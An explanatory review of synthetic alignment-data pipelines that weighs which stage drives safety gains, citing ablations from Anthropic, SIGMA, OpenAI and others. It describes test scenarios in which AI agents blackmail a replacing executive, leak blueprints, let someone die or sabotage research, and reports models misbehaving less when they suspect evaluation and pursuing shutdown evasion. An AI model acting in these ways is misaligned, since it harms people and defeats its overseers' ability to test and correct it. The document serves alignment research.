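# Which stages of synthetic data pipelines carry the alignment gains

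## How synthetic alignment data is made and tested

Synthetic alignment data is text that language models write and developers use to train a model to behave as they intend. It includes conversations in which an assistant handles a hard request well, and articles and stories about how an AI system should act. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous quantities of ordinary text, a phase called pretraining, and then shape its behavior with much smaller sets of chosen examples. People once wrote or graded most of those examples. Models now do much of this work, usually guided by written principles. Each example passes through several stages before training begins.

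Researchers disagree about which stage produces the improvement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a six-step pipeline and reports that one step, a final rewrite of each answer, accounted for a nineteenfold drop in the rate of harmful behaviour. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, October 2026) reports large improvements without rewriting any answers, and attributes much of the improvement to the design of the training tasks. Other experiments suggest that the improvement comes from the principles a model reads while it writes, the removal of bad examples, or the subject of the text.

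### Training methods and written principles

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model a prompt and an example answer, and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce that answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

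where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Every token of the answer enters the sum, so the student learns from the reasons in an answer as well as from its verdict.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The scorer is often a preference model, a second model trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. A data pipeline for RL therefore has to supply prompts and a way of scoring answers, while one for SFT has to supply finished answers. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of their experiments on conversation data because it let them try many datasets quickly. They report similar effects when they used the same prompts in RL.

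The teacher model writes the data, and the student model learns from it. Claude Sonnet 4 was both teacher and student in Anthropic's main experiments, partly because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour the team wanted to remove. The student therefore cannot have improved simply by copying a more capable model.

The written principles are usually set out in a constitution, or model spec, a document that states how a model should behave and often why. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains its reasons. It wrote the constitution primarily for Claude to read, and has Claude use it to produce training conversations, answers and rankings of answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its spec as a target for training and evaluation, written mainly for humans. OpenAI deliberately leaves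 the training recipe out of the spec, so a published spec may reveal very little about how a developer made its training data.

### The difficult-advice pipeline

Anthropic's six-step pipeline produced a small dataset of about 3 million tokens that the company calls "difficult advice". In each conversation, a user asks the assistant what to do in a situation where the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight.

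1. Split the constitution into sections, so that different prompts can address different parts.
2. Write a scenario in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft prompt, with guidance on what makes a good one, and improve it.
5. Generate an answer with extra instructions in the system prompt (the background text that a model reads before the user's message) that encourage responses in line with the constitution.
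6. Have Claude review the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

An appendix by Kutasov and colleagues describes the early steps. The process begins with a short summary of the behaviour that worries the developers, in this case the model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude reads the summary alongside the constitution and lists the relevant principles. It then proposes types of prompt for each principle and a scenario for each type. The developers therefore had the failure in mind from the start, even though the finished conversations look nothing like the tests.

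The prompt review in step 4 mostly checks for realism. Claude reviews a trial answer along with the prompt, because a bad answer can reveal a problem with the scenario. For example, if the system prompt claims that the model has a tool it plainly lacks, the model tends to reject the premise and never addresses the dilemma. Other flaws listed in the guidance are users who introduce themselves by name and user messages that are too long and tidy for a real person.

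In one published conversation, which the team picked at random, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of network capacity. The rule followed an automated response that cut power to 47,000 customers. Attackers have learned to exploit the approval delay, and the architect asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number, says the decision belongs with the operations teams and company leadership, and suggests a tiered scheme that allows immediate automated action when the measure is easy to reverse. The architect faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, which sets this data apart from the tests, where the AI itself must act. The team turned off extended thinking, the private reasoning that some models write before answering, so any reasoning the student model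 learns comes from the visible explanation.

In step 5, the teacher has the principles in its context while it writes. If developers then delete the principles and train the student on the answer alone, this is context distillation, which teaches the student to behave as though the principles were present. Anthropic did this with a companion dataset of imitation test scenarios, and the published grid conversation likewise includes only its own scenario's system prompt.

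Step 6 is a revision, a new answer made from a draft. A critique, which is a written assessment of the draft's faults, may come first. The six steps do not include filtering, though it is common elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues sample 16 answers to each prompt, use a judge model to keep only those that satisfy every section of their model spec, and train on the remaining answer that scores best against a checklist for that task. If no answer passes the judge, they drop the prompt. Unlike revision, which can produce an answer that no draft contained, this kind of filtering leaves the wording of answers unchanged.

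### Constitutional AI and the survey framework

The practice of having a model revise its own answers against written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), another Anthropic study. In the first of its two stages, which is supervised, researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt it to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that the intrusion violates the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The researchers can repeat this cycle, drawing a principle at random each time, and then use SFT to train a pretrained model on the final revisions.

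The second stage uses RL. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a constitutional principle. Those choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, train a preference model, which then scores the student's answers during RL. Bai and colleagues used only about ten short principles, so they didn't need anything like step 1 of the difficult-advice pipeline.

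The 2022 revisions and Anthropic's step 6 both rewrite drafts, but they start from very different drafts. The 2022 drafts came from a model that had not been trained to avoid harm and was not shown any principles, and they were often toxic. The difficult-advice drafts already reflect constitutional guidance, so a rewrite has less obvious harm to remove and must improve the answer in some other way.

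For a broader map there is Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey that divides the making of alignment data into three parts. Response synthesis generates candidate answers. Preference evaluation judges them. Preference instantiation turns the judgements into a form that a training algorithm can use, such as a score for one answer or a ranking of several. Song writes the resulting dataset as

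$$D = \{(x, y, s) \mid x \sim P(x),\ y \sim S(y \mid x),\ s \sim E(s \mid x, y)\},$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a set of candidate answers and $s$ the judgements on them. $P$ is the distribution that supplies prompts, $S$ the method of generating answers, and $E$ the evaluator.

The formula takes the prompts $P$ as given, so the framework leaves out the four of six difficult-advice steps that build them. This is a weakness if prompts turn out to matter most. Song also places Constitutional AI under preference evaluation and describes its critique-and-revision loop as a source of preference labels. In the 2022 method, that loop writes answers for SFT, and the labels come from separate comparisons in the RL stage. The table below therefore puts critique and revision under response synthesis.

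| Stage | Difficult advice | Constitutional AI | Survey framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario and prompt | Steps 1 to 4 | Prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harm | Outside the framework |
| Draft answer | Step 5, with guidance in view | Helpful-only model, no principles in view | Response synthesis |
| Revision | Step 6, with a section of the constitution in view | Critique, then revision, repeated | Response synthesis, by function |
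| Judging | No step listed | Choice between two answers | Preference evaluation |
| Form of the training signal | Finished answers for SFT | Finished answers, then a preference model's scores | Preference instantiation |

Some synthetic alignment data consists of documents rather than conversations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a pretrained model, generally before SFT and RL, on documents that resemble pretraining text and have content relevant to alignment. Its documents are generated from a short specification of a fact, rule or motivation, and the training mix contains an equal amount of ordinary text. In Anthropic's document pipeline, Claude chooses document types, divides them into subtypes, and writes and rewrites drafts. The final stage scores the documents and filters them by score. The question of which stages carry the alignment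 gains therefore applies to documents as well as conversations.

### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers give a model tools and record what it does. In the Agentic Misalignment tests, which Anthropic published in 2025, the model plays an email agent at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, it learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair, which it can use as blackmail. In other scenarios, it can leak confidential blueprints to a competitor, or cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal clashed with the company's plans, and ran each combination 100 times. A Claude model sorted the transcripts with some help from text matching. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful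 action.

The designers of these scenarios kept them narrow. They closed off honest ways out, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable, and adjusted the prompts to make two particular Claude models more likely to misbehave. With neither the threat nor the goal conflict, the models almost never misbehaved, though one leaked documents in 1 run out of 100. The rates therefore measure how a model acts under a specific kind of pressure and are weak evidence of how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. Models may also notice that they are being tested. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated.

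For the difficult-advice experiments, Kutasov and colleagues averaged the misalignment rate over three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to pursue its goal unethically through blackmail, sabotage of research, or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average rate of 22%. Newer models leave little room to measure improvement. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the Agentic Misalignment evaluation, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work. Haiku 4.5 was trained on imitations of such scenarios, so its score is weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. A 2026 follow-up from Anthropic examines other failures, including altered records and hidden code changes.

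*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent will carry out a plainly malicious order. It has 110 base tasks across 11 categories of harm, expanded to 440 by varying the detail and the hints. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The tools are harmless imitations. A scoring program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a judge model checks the content of the email. An agent that completes only part of a task earns partial credit, so the harm score measures how far agents get on average and is not a misalignment rate.

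Every harmful task also has a benign counterpart on the same topic, which catches models that look safe because they refuse everything or cannot use the tools. Zhang and colleagues combine the harm score $H$ and the benign score $B$ in a harmonic mean,

$$HM = \frac{2(100 - H)B}{(100 - H) + B}.$$

The starting model, Qwen 3.6-27B, has a harm score of 22.6 and a benign score of 76.6, which gives a combined score of 77.0.

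Rates from different tests, models or sets of scenarios aren't comparable. The 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 and the 22.6 for Qwen, for example, describe unrelated things. On Agentic Misalignment, Qwen 3.6-27B starts at 79.1%, averaged over blackmail, leaking and murder. Claude Sonnet 4's 79% rate in the original tests was for blackmail alone, with both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement. Without the goal conflict, its rate falls to 25%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in the research-sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Only comparisons between students that share a starting model and a test can show the effect of a stage.

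### Ablations and the five views

Researchers usually look for such differences with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method and measures the effect. For a data pipeline, this means rebuilding the dataset without one stage, training a fresh copy of the student on it, and running the same tests. If $m(D)$ is the misalignment rate after training on the full dataset $D$, and $D_{-k}$ is the dataset without stage $k$, then the measured contribution of the stage is $m(D_{-k}) - m(D)$. This contribution depends on which other stages remain. If two stages do the same job, removing either one can have no measurable effect because the other still does it. Some stages also can't be removed entirely. An experimenter can skip step 6 of the difficult-advice pipeline and train on the drafts, but can remove only the guidance from step 5, since something has to answer the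 prompt.

The experiments have not settled which of five views is right. The first is that the gain comes from the scenarios and prompts, because a student learns judgement only from cases that require it. The second is that it comes from giving the teacher the principles in context while it answers, so that its first draft already contains most of what the student needs. The third is that it comes from rewriting, because revising with the constitution in context improves even a good draft. The fourth is that it comes from filtering, because a teacher already produces good answers some of the time and developers only need to discard the rest. The fifth is that subject matter is more important than processing, so text about the right things will improve a model even if developers do little to polish it.

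## The view that scenarios and prompts carry the gain

The main reason to think that scenarios and prompts matter most is that training a model on one more good answer changes very little if the model already answers that question well. A model can learn judgement only from cases where a careless answer goes wrong, so improving the answers to easy questions is no substitute for harder questions.

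In reinforcement learning, the arithmetic makes the point exact. Zhang and colleagues train with GRPO, a common RL method that compares a model's answers to the same prompt with one another. The student writes $G$ answers, a scorer gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

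If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, none beats the average and the student learns nothing from that prompt. This happens when a prompt is so easy that every answer passes or so hard that every answer fails.

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse et al., 2026) measured the effect in training for skill rather than good behaviour. Its system, developed at Meta, writes questions about computer science papers and tests each one on a weak model and a strong model. Questions from a single attempt barely separated the two, which averaged 0.677 and 0.696. The system kept writing new questions until the weak model scored below 0.5 and the strong one scored at least 0.65, with a gap of at least 20 points. This took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of the failed rounds produced a question that was too easy.

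The team then used RL to train two copies of the weak model, one on 1,300 refined questions and the other on 1,300 single-attempt questions. On a test of single-attempt questions, the copy trained on refined questions scored 0.774 and the other 0.727. The gap was wider on a test of refined questions, at 0.632 against 0.500. However, each question came with its own scoring guide, so the two training sets differed in more than their questions. By contrast, the single-attempt legal questions were so hard that the weak model averaged 0.159 and often scored zero, so the system had to make them easier.

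### How SIGMA builds its tasks

SIGMA, Zhang and colleagues' six-step pipeline, applies a similar idea to alignment. One model, Qwen 3.6-27B, writes the tasks, checks them and later trains on them. People supply a model spec and general guidance, including a list of 12 domains, such as medicine, creative writing and national security. The guidance also lists three sources of trouble: a user who may have harmful intentions, outside material such as an email that contains instructions, and a model with an incentive to protect its own goals or avoid oversight.

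1. The model lists contrasts between honest and dishonest behaviour, each in at most a dozen words and with no setting.
2. It assigns each contrast to a domain and writes a seed scenario, a situation of one or two sentences in which something pushes against the right choice.
3. In a separate call, the model acts as a critic and drops seeds that are too specific, repeat another seed, or allow only a good or only a bad version. This left 935 seeds.
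4. A task designer agent, which is the same model with access to a Linux shell, receives a seed and one section of the spec. It writes two closely matched tasks that differ in one decisive fact. Each task has a prompt, a rubric (a list of pass-or-fail criteria), a successful answer and two faulty ones.
5. Three verifiers check the pair.
6. If any verifier rejects the pair, the agent receives an explanation, revises its work and submits it again, until all three accept it or the agent runs out of attempts.

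One published pair of prompts concerns an AI research assistant that manages data for an ecological monitoring project. The assistant retrieves information faster when it keeps old data, which gives it a motive to keep more than it should. A scientist requests an analysis that uses data from a discontinued phase of the project, and the project lead approves. In one prompt, the lead also lets the assistant keep the old data for future queries. In the other, the lead approves a one-time analysis and does not authorise keeping the data. The prompts are otherwise identical.

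An assistant fails the rubric if it deletes the data to be safe in the first version or keeps it in the second. To do well on both, a student has to base its response on what the lead authorised, rather than learn to be cautious in every case or to treat certain topics as dangerous.

The first verifier checks that the successful answer meets every criterion in the rubric and that each faulty answer fails the criteria the agent meant it to fail. The second checks that neither the rubric nor the successful answer conflicts with the spec. The third checks difficulty by having Qwen answer the prompts without seeing the spec. At least one of its answers must fail at least one criterion.

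That is a fairly low bar for difficulty, because an answer can fail for reasons other than ethics. In the ecology example, one criterion requires specific details of the analysis, so a vague but ethical answer would fail it. Eight attempts at each of the 935 seeds (7,480 in total) produced 7,137 accepted pairs, or 14,274 prompts. Zhang and colleagues then discarded the worked answers, which they had used only to check the tasks.

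### What refinement adds

Training on the finished tasks reduced Qwen's average rate on Agentic Misalignment from 79.1% to 3.8% with SFT and to 9.0% with RL. The training prompts only ask the model in a single exchange what it would do and why, whereas in the tests it acts through tools over several turns.

To measure what verification and refinement contribute, Zhang and colleagues trained on the first correctly formatted version of each task from the designer agent's sessions, before the agent had received any feedback from the verifiers. They used the same RL settings. The average misalignment rate was 20.3%, more than double the 9.0% for refined tasks. The harm score on AgentHarm fell only slightly, from 14.9 to 14.4. The benign score fell from 76.9 to 74.0, which lowered the combined score from 80.8 to 79.4.

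The whole increase in misalignment came from the blackmail scenario, where the rate rose from 26.7% to 61.0%. Leaking stayed at zero, and the murder rate went from 0.3% to zero. With 300 runs of each scenario, chance in the test runs can't explain a 34-point gap. But the 300 blackmail runs all repeat a single story, so they are much better evidence about that story than about unethical behaviour in general.

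The effect was small or absent on two other tests. On InstrumentalEval, which measures how often a model pursues goals such as evading shutdown, the rate rose from 28.9% to 35.5%. The test has only 76 scenarios, and the 95% interval around the first figure extends about eight points either way. Scores hardly changed on SycophancyEval, which checks whether a model ends up with the right answer after a user challenges it.

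The first versions of the tasks also lowered the misalignment rate by 58.8 points, about 84% of the 70.1-point drop achieved with the refined versions. If SIGMA's tasks are responsible for its gains, then most of those gains come from features this ablation left in place, such as the seeds and the paired design.

Two other RL runs come closer to isolating the effect of the prompts, since both used the same reward, a score for compliance with the spec alone. One run used SIGMA's prompts, and the other used a similar number that Qwen had written directly from the list of domains and threats. SIGMA's prompts led to less misalignment on the Agentic Misalignment tests (16.0% against 25.1%) but a worse harm score on AgentHarm (26.7 against 16.4). The untrained model scored 22.6 on AgentHarm, so SIGMA's prompts gave no benefit there without the matching rubrics.

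### How many tasks each scenario needs

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts, or times the designer agent worked on each seed. They kept the seeds fixed, made each smaller dataset a subset of the next larger one, and this time trained with SFT.

| Rollouts per seed | Agentic Misalignment, average (%) | Blackmail only (%) | AgentHarm harm score | AgentHarm combined score | InstrumentalEval (%) |
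|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 92.3 | 22.6 | 77.0 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 21.7 | 16.0 | 79.6 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 16.3 | 78.0 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 81.5 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 80.7 | 19.7 |

A single rollout per seed, roughly an eighth of the data, produced 92% of the drop in misalignment. A second rollout helped on that test, but further rollouts brought no consistent improvement. The agent uses a different section of the spec each time it returns to a seed, so a second rollout adds a new principle as well as more text.

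These results fit the idea that a modest number of good scenarios is enough, but they are weak evidence that the scenarios cause the gain. The number of seeds never changed, so the experiment can't show whether a student needs 935 situations or would do as well with 100. The answers in all four datasets also came from the same process, with the spec in view, and that process could be why even the smallest dataset was effective.

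### Honeypots against difficult advice

Anthropic's experiments directly compare two kinds of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new honeypots, some of which gave an assistant the chance to sabotage a competing AI system. With extra instructions guiding the answers, training on about 30 million tokens of this data reduced the average misalignment rate from 22% to about 3%, and training on about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

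In the difficult-advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only advises. Training on this data achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens, 1/28 the size of the larger honeypot dataset, even though the difficult-advice conversations look much less like the test.

The team also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures than the honeypots. The model trained on difficult advice did best on its overall measure of misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either size of honeypot dataset. In its shorter account, Anthropic writes that training on prompts very similar to the test "did not improve performance on our held-out automated alignment assessment". A model trained on thousands of near copies of a test can do well on it by learning what to do in that particular kind of story, which is not possible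 when the training data is advice about copyright disputes and power grids.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic honeypots and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

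The main weakness of the comparison is that the answers differed along with the scenarios. Only the difficult-advice answers went through the final rewrite. Without the rewrite, training on difficult advice left the misalignment rate on the honeypot tests at 19%. Training on honeypot answers written with similar guidance, also without a rewrite, lowered it to 3%, though with ten times as much text. On these tests, the advice scenarios look efficient only when combined with rewritten answers. The audit result could still be due to the scenarios. To find out, researchers would have to audit a model trained on difficult advice without the rewrite, or on honeypots with it.

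### Unused tools and varied system prompts

An RL experiment by Kutasov and colleagues avoids this problem because the student writes its own answers and no teacher polishes them. The team started from a lightly trained version of the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the original training prompts contained a harmful request or an attempt to trick the model into complying, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers left the user messages unchanged but added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to describe circumstances where helping would be acceptable.

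The tools in the new prompts were never necessary or useful, and every conversation included a person, so the prompts still looked little like the honeypot tests. But mixing them with the plain prompts made the model improve faster on those tests. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant.

Their explanation for the original misbehaviour makes this result plausible. Nearly all of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools, and they think the models had not learned how to behave when given tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) similarly found that safe behaviour in text did not carry over to tool calls in six models. Under neutral instructions, the share of interactions without a forbidden tool call ranged from 21% to 80%, depending on the model. Among interactions in which the model used any tool, the range was only 11% to 24%, and the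 models that looked safest overall were mostly those that used tools less often.

That finding also suggests another explanation of Anthropic's result. A model that trains with tools it never needs might learn not to use them, which would lower its misalignment rate without improving its judgement. Testing the model on harmless tasks that require tools, like the benign half of AgentHarm, would show whether this happened. The experiment also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the faster improvement could come from either.

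### The same conversations with a different reward

The strongest evidence against the view that prompts alone carry the gain comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The team generated realistic dilemmas by giving a language model one of twelve domains and a description of a trait, such as honesty or openness to correction. Each dilemma came with criteria for a good answer. The team replaced 5% of an ordinary RL training mix with this data and compared the resulting model with one trained with the same amount of compute on the ordinary mix alone.

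The model trained with the dilemmas did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built by other groups and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In a second version, the new data contained only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The new data included no coding dilemmas, so what the model learned from the health conversations was fairly general.

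Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the reward is responsible for the broad improvement and that the dataset alone is not. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original reward produced significant gains on seven.

This rules out the simplest form of the view, that exposure to hard questions is enough. The gain could still depend on pairing each question with its own standard for judging the answer. In both the OpenAI and the SIGMA data, a model writes the criteria along with the scenario, and a criterion such as "does not keep the data after this analysis" would make no sense with a different prompt. The reverse experiment would apply a reward for good character to ordinary, undemanding prompts. If that worked equally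 well, there would be little reason to credit the scenarios with the gain.

### Choosing a prompt and polishing it

In Anthropic's own ablation, improving prompts had almost no benefit. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the prompt review (step 4 of the difficult-advice pipeline), the misalignment rate was 2%, within the error bars of the full pipeline's result. The rate could have risen much higher, since skipping the rewrite of the answers raised it to 19%. The team expects that newer models could write and improve a prompt in one step.

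But that review is mostly about realism, and the dilemmas from the earlier steps were kept. SIGMA's ablation also kept its dilemmas and removed only the refinement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAlign*, report a similar pattern in a pipeline where one model searches for prompts that make another break a rule. Removing any one of three parts of the search lowered compliance with the spec, but every reduced version still beat the untrained model. All three experiments are about refining prompts, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if the prompts posed no dilemma at all.

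SIGMA's refinement may have mattered more than Anthropic's because it changed more than the prompts. Two of its three verifiers check the rubrics and worked answers, and the agent uses their feedback to correct its criteria. In RL those criteria help determine which answers the student learns to repeat, so a faulty rubric directly harms training. The extra blackmail after training on unrefined tasks could therefore come from worse scoring. Zhang and colleagues ran the ablation only with RL. An SFT version would have shown the effect of the prompts more clearly, because in their SFT method a rubric only ranks answers that have already passed a check against the spec.

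Even then, a better prompt might help only because it leads the teacher to write a better answer, which is what SFT trains the student to reproduce. A teacher has no reason to discuss the limits of its authority when asked how to reset a password, but if it is asked whether to loosen a safety rule on a power grid, it has to weigh speed against oversight and explain its choice. The student then learns from that explanation. An experimenter can't easily separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the answer, because an answer written for one dilemma rarely makes sense as a reply to another.

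## The view that principles in context carry the gain

Experimenters can't easily separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of its answer, but they can keep the prompts fixed and change the teacher model's context. If adding a few sentences of principles to that context is enough to turn weak training answers into strong ones, elaborate scenario writing and later polishing matter less. Several experiments support this view, although one of Anthropic's results is hard to reconcile with it.

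### How context distillation works

In context distillation, the teacher $p_T$ receives the principles $S$ along with a prompt $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The student then trains on the prompt and the answer without the principles:

$$y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid S, x), \qquad \max_\theta \ \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Averaged over the teacher's answers, the quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid S, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) - H.$$

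The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution of answers is from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two match. $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which doesn't depend on the student. Training therefore makes the student, without the principles in its context, answer more like the teacher does with them.

When teacher and student start as the same model, as in Anthropic's main experiments and in SIGMA, the whole training signal comes from how $S$ changes the model's answers. If the model would have given the same answers without $S$, the two distributions already match and the student has nothing to learn. The student also learns little or nothing if developers leave $S$ in the training prompts, because it practises answers it already gives when it reads $S$, and it may be no better when $S$ is missing. Developers could instead include the principles in every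 prompt after release, but a long constitution would take up context and computing power in every conversation.

*P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leaving the added text in hurts performance, though for mathematics rather than good behaviour. Its RL method selects problems that a model solves in at most one of six attempts, and searches for prompt templates that help it succeed. The model writes solutions with a template in its prompt, but training treats each solution as a response to the question alone.

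With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.5% for ordinary RL. When the team left the templates in the training prompts, average accuracy fell to 55.6%, lower than with ordinary RL. Lu and colleagues call this a dependency effect, meaning that the model learned to rely on help that the tests did not provide. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 59.8% to 36.5%, but on one benchmark, Minerva, it rose by almost four points.

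A related experiment tested which tokens in an answer produce the gain. The team took the ratio of each token's probability without the template to its probability with it, and ignored tokens whose ratio fell outside set limits. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.3% with no limits and 64.0% with limits of 0.01 and 10. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, which leave only the tokens that the template barely affects, it averaged 58.3%, slightly below ordinary RL at 59.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from tokens that the template made noticeably more or less likely, though the most extreme of them made training unstable.

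Lu and colleagues also found that templates written with help from a stronger model raised scores more while they were in the prompt, but produced a weaker student than templates the model had developed itself (58.5% against 63.0% in the clearest case, with Qwen3-4B). They suggest that a model learns reasoning more easily when it resembles the model's own. Mathematics has answers that a program can check, and a template gives a hint about method rather than a statement of values, so these figures are not a basis for predicting how much alignment training would suffer if developers left the principles in.

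### Deliberative alignment

The best-known alignment method built on context distillation is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its o-series models. These models write a chain of thought, a stretch of private reasoning, before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Collect prompts sorted by type of safety issue, and put the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt for each.
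3. Have the model reason and answer with the policy in view.
4. Filter the results with a reward model that can read the policy.
5. Remove the policy from the prompts, and use SFT to train the model on both the reasoning and the answers.
6. Continue with RL, using the same reward model to score new answers.

The reasoning in these examples refers to the policy and applies it to the case, so the student learns what the policy contains as well as which answers comply with it. In one example, a user uses a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. With no policy text in its prompt, the o1 model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids help with evading law enforcement, notices that the cipher is meant to avoid a refusal, and refuses.

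OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, where it says the principles serve only to produce training labels and the model never learns their content. That description is fair for the RL stage but less so for the supervised stage, where the student trains on answers that the principles helped to revise, though those answers need not mention any principle.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. Those models differ from o1 in almost every respect, so the comparison can't show how much the policy text contributed. OpenAI's ablations of the training stages are more useful. The paper's introduction, reprinted with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, summarises them as showing that supervising the reasoning gives the model a strong starting point, which RL then refines.

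*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports results for a related method in models that take images as well as text. SFT trains the model to reflect on its own answers in light of a safety policy, and RL reinforces this behavior. Across three kinds of jailbreak, the average safety rate was 43.9% before training, 81.6% with RL alone and 90.2% with SFT alone. On one attack, the rate was 59.5% with RL alone, 90.5% with SFT alone and 97.0% with both.

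Comparisons of SFT with RL are relevant to the role of context because the two methods use the principles at different points. In SFT, the model that writes the answers has the principles in its context, whereas in RL usually only the scorer does. The RL student therefore has to produce good answers before the scorer can reward them.

Zhang and colleagues ran both SFT and RL on the plain prompts that Qwen wrote without SIGMA's task design. For SFT, Qwen answered each prompt once with the whole spec in view and an instruction to reason over the relevant sections and cite them. Training on those answers cut the average misalignment rate on Agentic Misalignment from 79.1% to 11.6%, compared with 25.1% for the RL run that rewarded compliance with the spec. On this test, the spec helped more when Qwen used it to write answers than when the judge used it to score them. But the two runs also differed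 in that SFT trained the student on the teacher's reasoning, while the RL judge saw only final answers.

The 11.6% is also evidence against the view that scenarios carry the gain. SIGMA's full SFT pipeline reached 3.8%, so plain prompts with the spec in context, one answer each and no selection, achieved about 90% of the same reduction. Zhang and colleagues dropped OpenAI's filtering step because, in a pilot, every sampled answer written with the spec in context already satisfied the judge. Qwen was both writer and judge, however, so it may have missed some of its own faults. The evidence would be much stronger with a control that trains on Qwen's answers to the same prompts, written without the spec. In theory a model learns almost nothing from imitating its own ordinary answers, and the experiment would take little compute.

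After SFT, Qwen's reasoning names specific sections of the spec that are no longer in its prompt. To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues turned off reasoning during the tests. The SFT student's misalignment rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, while the untrained model's rose only from 79.1% to 84.0%. About 60% of the improvement remained without any reasoning, and the rest depended on it. But the rate also rose similarly for the RL student (from 9.0% to 32.5%), which never trained on reasoning that cites the spec, so citing sections may matter less than reasoning about ethics in some form.

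Evidence from released models also suggests that SFT matters more than developers might expect. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT data alone. The resulting models scored very close to the production models on safety benchmarks. This supports the idea that example answers can produce most of a model's safe behaviour, but it doesn't show whether principles in the writer's context made those answers good.

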